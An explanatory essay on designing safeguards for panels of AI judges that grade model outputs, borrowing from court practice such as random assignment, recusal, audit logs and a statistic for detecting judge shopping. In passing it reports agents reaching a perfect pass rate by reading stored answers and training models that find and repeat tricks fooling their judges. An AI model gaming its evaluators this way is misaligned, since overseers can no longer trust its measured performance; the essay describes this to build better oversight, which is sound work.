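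Repetition does not reveal a bias that all the judges share. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, the average ratings from two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, were only about 0.2 points apart on a scale from 1 to 7, so comparing them would have raised no concern. But both were below the human average, by 1.03 and 0.82 points.

To find such errors, the judges need shared test cases with known answers that come from outside the group of judges. For code, the answers can come from thorough tests, and for mathematics, from a proof checker. A developer can also plant an error in a good output, or ask experts to label outputs without showing them any AI verdicts.

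Suppose five judges evaluate 200 test cases known to be bad, and each wrongly accepts 20. If all five accept the same 20, they agree on every case, and a majority vote accepts those 20. If each accepts a different 20, they disagree on 100 cases, but a majority vote correctly rejects all 200. A review that measured only agreement would still rate the first panel higher.

### Catching drift

An AI judge with fixed parameters can still change in use. Its provider may replace the model behind the same name, or the developer's staff may edit the instructions or move the threshold. Rerunning the same test cases after every known change, and at regular intervals in case one goes unannounced, would catch this.

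Suppose a judge accepted 20 of 200 bad cases in March and 34 of 200 in June. If the cases were different each time, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time even if the judge had not changed. If the cases were the same, the developer can count the verdicts that changed. If 18 bad cases went from rejected to accepted and 4 went the other way, a split that lopsided would arise by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. Reusing cases therefore lets the developer detect drift with fewer labels, and the 18 newly accepted cases may show what the judge has started to miss.

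Comparing judges with one another would not catch drift that affects all of them. Seattle's restaurant inspectors show how such drift can happen. When the county began posting restaurant ratings, it also hired independent inspectors to record food risks without reporting them to the restaurants. Ho and Elias report that after about eighteen months the ratings had no appreciable effect on those risks, but the county's own inspectors were citing fewer critical violations. They infer that the ratings had made the county's inspectors more lenient. If those inspectors had all become equally lenient, they would have looked as consistent as before in peer review.

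A fixed set of test cases goes out of date as models start producing new kinds of bad output. Developers who keep adjusting a judge until it passes the test may also improve it only on those cases. A developer could keep 200 old cases to detect changes in the judge and add 50 newly labeled ones each month to detect changes in the outputs it receives. If the false acceptance rate stays at 10 percent on the old cases but reaches 25 percent on several months of new ones, the judge probably hasn't changed, and the developer should look at how the new outputs differ.

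## How would the safeguards work together in an AI system?

No single safeguard covers every way a verdict can go wrong, so a developer would have to run several on the same outputs. The example in this section and its numbers are invented. A developer evaluates 10,000 outputs a day from its own model. It has four code judges, three medical judges, three safety judges and five general ones, plus a stronger, more expensive judge for doubtful cases. The example also includes some precautions that courts take before a case arrives and after it ends.

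### Before the first output

Under the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Courts Constitution Act* (1975), a German court can change its yearly assignment plan during the year only if a judge or panel has too much or too little work, or if a judge transfers or is absent for a long time. The developer could publish its assignment rule before each quarter, listing the eligible judges, their exact versions and thresholds, the route keys, the drawing procedure and every permitted exception. It could then change the rule only if a provider withdrew a judge or a judge failed the shared test cases, and the change would apply only to later outputs.

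The route key in this example is the type of task, which the system determines from the product the user opened. Each day, the system sends 3,000 outputs to code judges, 1,000 to medical judges, 1,000 to safety judges, and 5,000 to general judges. If a general answer contains code, a code judge also reviews it, and both judges must accept it.

A trained router may not be more precise. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) tested one that chose between a group of small judging programs and a language-model judge. Although the training data showed which of the two to use for each output, the router barely beat random selection. A router can also be expensive. Zhu and colleagues count any model call that produces a route key as part of the cost, so having a language model read every request would add 10,000 calls a day.

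Whoever writes the rule should have no stake in the verdicts. At all but the smallest German courts, the plan is written by the court's president and a group of judges elected by their colleagues in a secret ballot. Gugliuzza and Anderson want American district courts to consult committees that include lawyers for plaintiffs, defendants and the government. The Western District of Texas already had a rules committee, but it seems to have dealt only with the local rules, and judges could write their own standing orders without any set process.

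In the example, the team that trains the model should not write the rule. A separate evaluation team would be better, but it shares an employer and possibly a release date with the training team, so a customer or an outside auditor on a fixed fee would be more independent. Whoever writes the rule should have no discretion over individual cases afterward. Kern warns that even a court's president could misuse such discretion, for example by giving an asylum case to a judge known to be hostile to foreigners.

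### Which judges have to step aside?

Recusal means a judge with an interest in a case withdraws from it. In 1955 the US Supreme Court wrote that "no man can be a judge in his own case." The Wall Street Journal reported that Rodney Gilstrap, the East Texas patent judge, had presided over 130 cases involving companies in which Gilstrap or relatives owned stock. Gugliuzza and Anderson doubt that the shares influenced Gilstrap's rulings, because the large technology companies in those cases often tried to leave the court. But Gugliuzza and Anderson still think Gilstrap should have stepped aside, because a judge's interest in a case is enough to require recusal, even without proof of bias.

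For AI judges, the equivalent rule is that a model should not evaluate its own output, output from a model in the same family, or output from a model that learned from its text. A blanket rule is useful because self-preference varies between judges and is hard to measure. The rule will sometimes exclude a judge unnecessarily. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did not favor its own family.

Recusal leaves fewer judges to draw from. If two of four code judges belonged to the evaluated model's family, the other two would each evaluate half the code outputs. If three did, the remaining judge would evaluate all of them, and assignment could no longer be random. The 15 judges in the example are those left after recusal. Some may still favor the developer's models, as GPT-6 Luna favored Anthropic's, so the developer should also compare each judge's errors on outputs from different companies.

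### A public rule and a secret draw

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires that anyone be able to tell from a court's assignment plan which judge will get a case. This makes assignments easy to check, but it also helps a lawyer who can choose when to file get a preferred judge. A lottery is harder to exploit, but it is also harder to check because a rigged result can look just like a fair one.

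Poland has fought over this since January 2018, when the Justice Ministry's software, known as SLPS, began drawing judges. The Moje Państwo Foundation (2021), which campaigned for access to the algorithm, cites press reports that the system repeatedly assigned one person's politically sensitive trials to the same judge. With 20 judges, a random draw would give all three of a person's trials to the same judge once in 400 times. In a country where thousands of people have three trials, this would happen to some of them by chance, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

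The foundation litigated for four years before Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the ministry had to disclose the algorithm, a step-by-step description of the draw. DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* notes that the ruling left the limits of public access uncertain. In a separate case, a court held that the program's source code was not public information and that releasing it would threaten security. Sieć Obywatelska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* argues that the public cannot oversee the system without the code.

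The dispute then reached the European Union's Court of Justice. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* describes how a Warsaw court released a judge from several cases and SLPS drew a replacement. Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advised the Court, concluded in March 2026 that a random draw is acceptable if it has safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. But Spielmann objected to the step before the draw because Polish law let a court body take cases away from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons.

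On October 15, the Court accepted a bench drawn this way, after the first judge had asked to be released, as an independent and impartial tribunal. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the Court also said that the system should have transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorized interference. Spielmann's objection would apply equally to a developer that removes a strict judge before holding an honest lottery.

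Cryptography offers a way to keep a draw secret beforehand and let anyone check it afterward:

1. The developer picks a long secret number and publishes a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint does not reveal the number, but it would expose a later substitution.
2. The system collects a batch of outputs and gives each one a serial number.
3. An outside source, such as a public lottery, produces a random number.
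4. A published formula combines the secret number, the public number and the serial number to select each judge.
5. After the verdicts, the developer reveals the secret number, and anyone can repeat the draw.

The model cannot predict its judge because it lacks the secret number, and the developer has to choose that number before the public one exists, so it cannot pick a favorable secret. But the developer could refuse to reveal the secret after a day of unfavorable results, so the rule should treat a missing number as a failed draw.

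### One day of verdicts

Suppose 10 percent of the outputs in every group are bad. General judges accept 20 percent of bad outputs. Specialists accept an average of 10 percent of bad outputs within their field and 40 percent outside it. Every judge, including the stronger one, rejects 5 percent of good outputs.

| Step | Extra judge calls | Bad outputs still accepted | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
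| One general judge for everything | 0 | 200 | 450 |
| Random draw among the judges in each field | 0 | 162 | 450 |
| Specialists may decline | 400 | 157 | 450 |
| Code judge added to general answers with code | 438 | 151 | 471 |
| Doubtful acceptances go to the stronger judge | 600 | 109 | 498 |
| Experts recheck 1 percent of acceptances | 0 (86 expert reviews) | 108 | 498 |
| All 16 judges take 200 shared test cases a week | 457 | 108 | 498 |

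The first improvement comes from using specialists. It would be larger, but 400 of the 5,000 outputs sent to them fall outside their fields, such as a legal explanation written in response to a request for code. The specialists decline 300 of these and mistakenly decline another 100 that are within their fields. General judges decide the 400 declined outputs instead, which prevents about five false acceptances.

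The added code judge checks the 438 general answers that contain code and were accepted by a general judge. Ten of these are bad, and the code judge catches six, assuming that the two judges share some weaknesses. The judges mark 600 acceptances as doubtful, including 60 of the 151 remaining bad answers, and the stronger judge catches 42 of those 60. The other 91 bad answers pass because the judges were confident in accepting them.

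The experts find about one bad output a day, but they mainly help by estimating how many remain. After 30 days they would have reviewed about 2,580 accepted outputs, enough to estimate the share of bad ones at roughly 0.8 to 1.7 percent. The shared test cases catch none of the day's errors, but they show when a judge has changed.

The safeguards add about 1,900 judge calls, or 19 percent. If the stronger judge costs five times as much per call, they add about 44 percent to the cost of judging. Escalation uses 14 calls for each bad output it catches, while declining uses 80, so a developer on a tight budget should probably drop declining first.

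The cost of escalation depends heavily on the first judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast decision models that passed uncertain cases to the language model Opus. On the LLMBar test, a strong first judge called Jev escalated 10 percent of cases. Jev and Opus together were right 90.7 percent of the time at 15 percent of the cost of using Opus alone, which was right 91.7 percent of the time. A weaker first judge had to escalate 80 percent of cases to come within one point of Opus. On the JudgeBench test, even Jev had to escalate 60 percent of cases, and the combined accuracy was still 2.1 points below that of Opus alone.

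The random draw doesn't catch ordinary errors, but it helps when someone tries to steer outputs to a particular judge. If the four code judges wrongly accept 25, 5, 5 and 5 percent of bad code, a fair draw lets through an average of 10 of every 100 bad outputs, while a developer who could choose the most lenient judge would get 25 through.

### What the log has to record

Courts learned the value of records partly from cases where records were missing. In Bulgaria, the Supreme Judicial Council investigated how a judge had received the insolvency case of Corporate Commercial Bank. The Sofia City Court said internet problems had kept it from sending the record of the first draw, but the council found no evidence of them, according to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*. The Sofia City Prosecutor's Office (2020) reported that an audit found a user with access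 to one court could assign cases in another. The system's logs also showed suspicious activity from several internet addresses.

*Minimum Judicial Standards IV* (2014), from the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary, calls for courts to make their assignment method public, record the reasons for every departure from it, and tell the parties who their judge is in time for them to object. It deliberately leaves out a standard on outside audits. The Bulgarian cases suggest that this was a mistake, since a court can lose or alter its own records.

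In the example, the log should record each output's route key, eligible judges, draw, judge version and verdict. It should also record every decline, retry, timeout and manual change, with the reason for each. The people who make exceptions should not be able to edit the log.

The system should also log exceptions that its software makes automatically. In an early prototype of Wahi's system, the model that rewrites instructions replaced a code judge's scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The software then entered a 3 out of 5 each time without any warning. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system adopted the broken instructions. A log that counted missing ratings would have exposed the problem immediately.

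### A simple test for judge shopping

With such a log, an auditor can compare the judges who heard the outputs with those who could have heard them:

D = average leniency of the judges used − average leniency of all eligible judges.

The first average counts each judge once for every output it heard, and the second counts every eligible judge equally. Leniency here is the share of known bad test cases that a judge accepts. For the four code judges, the eligible average is (25 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4, or 10 percent. If each hears a quarter of the outputs, D is zero. If the lenient judge hears 40 percent and the others 20 percent each, the average for the judges used is

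0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13 percent,

so D is 3 points. With 3,000 outputs a day, a fair draw would keep D within about 0.3 points of zero on 95 percent of days, so a gap of 3 points would be strong evidence that the draw was not working as published. In a batch of 40 outputs, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

Bulgarian journalists used similar reasoning on court records. Bivol, an investigative news site, found that one juror had served in 24 of 27 cases. It calculated that a fair draw would almost never produce this. An inquiry by the Supreme Judicial Council confirmed that the allocation had not been random.

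D can miss some kinds of shopping. To catch a developer who removes strict judges before the draw, the auditor has to compare the judges used with the published list, not with the judges left in the pool. To catch a developer who redraws after an unwelcome verdict, the auditor has to include the discarded draws. D also misses outputs disguised to reach a more lenient field, because it compares judges only within a field.

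### Do the conditions hold for AI?

The table shows what each safeguard needs in court and whether an AI system can supply it. The last column is mostly inferred from evidence on each safeguard separately.

| Safeguard | What it depends on in court | Does that hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral route key | Someone other than the party describes the case | Often, but not when an agent describes its own subtasks |
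| Random draw | Several qualified judges and no second draw | Yes, if the developer keeps enough judges and controls retries |
| Declining | One court has to take the case in the end | Yes, a general judge can always decide |
| Appeal or escalation | The loser knows about the error and objects | Mostly no, since nobody appeals a wrong acceptance |
| Random recheck | The reviewer is more accurate and independent | Yes for code with good tests; otherwise it needs experts |
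| Shared test cases | Judges decide the same cases, with known answers | Better than in court, although answers cost money |
| Advance publication | Parties cannot reshape cases to fit the rule | Only partly, because training can reshape outputs |
| Independent rule-writer | The author gains nothing from the verdicts | Rarely within one company |
| Recusal | The judge's interests are known and others can step in | Partly, because training data is often secret |
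| Logging | The record is complete and hard to alter | Yes, at little cost |

AI judges have an advantage over courts because they can all evaluate the same case. If every judge in a field evaluated every output in the example, nobody could choose among them, but this would take 43,000 calls a day instead of 10,000. A developer could limit this to the 1,000 medical outputs, which would add 2,000 calls. Shared errors limit the benefit, since nine models were worth only about two independent votes in Kohli's tests.

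A model in training also gets far more attempts than any litigant. Cedar Lane filed 18 patent suits in a month, which is a lot for one company. The models in Lyu and colleagues' experiments wrote 256 answers per training step, which would be 256,000 in 1,000 steps. Over that many attempts, a trick that fools the judges once in 10,000 tries would earn a reward about 26 times. Courts can tolerate a rare loophole because few people will find it, but a model in training can find it and repeat it. Anyone who uses these verdicts as rewards therefore needs more rechecks than someone who only filters finished outputs.

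### Running several safeguards together

The evidence for using these safeguards together is limited. Wahi's system, PROCTOR, comes fairly close to combining them. It separates roles, uses fixed checks, and keeps a scorecard of every round. It also includes canary cases, which no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Wahi had seen agents reach a 100 percent pass rate by reading stored answers, when their real ability was 68 percent.

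PROCTOR does not draw its judges at random, and all its models come from one family, which would violate the recusal rule in the example. Wahi reports production results without removing one safeguard at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed. In one case, a wrong label in the test data led the system to delete correct compliance rules, so shared test cases need checking too. A developer could learn more about each safeguard's effect by randomly switching individual safeguards on and off for different batches and having experts label a sample from each.

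### When one good judge is enough

Many outputs don't justify using all these safeguards. On a summary-rating task, Zhu and colleagues' method stopped after one judge, whose risk was 0.045. Using all the judges raised the risk to 0.060 and cost seven times as much.

In the example, the full system stops 92 more bad outputs a day than a single general judge, but it also rejects 48 more good ones. Suppose an ordinary judge call costs 1 cent, a call to the stronger judge 5 cents and an expert review $10. The full system then costs about $904 more a day, or nearly $10 for each additional bad output stopped. That is worth paying when an output might contain a wrong drug dose, but not when the risk is a clumsy product description. Expert reviews account for $860 of the extra cost, so without them it falls to about 48 cents per additional bad output stopped.

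For low-stakes work, a developer could reasonably use one judge from another company and have experts check ten of its acceptances a day. There would be no draw to manipulate, but the developer could still shop for a favorable judge when it first chose one. Publishing that choice before seeing any verdicts and logging every later change would guard against this with almost no effort.
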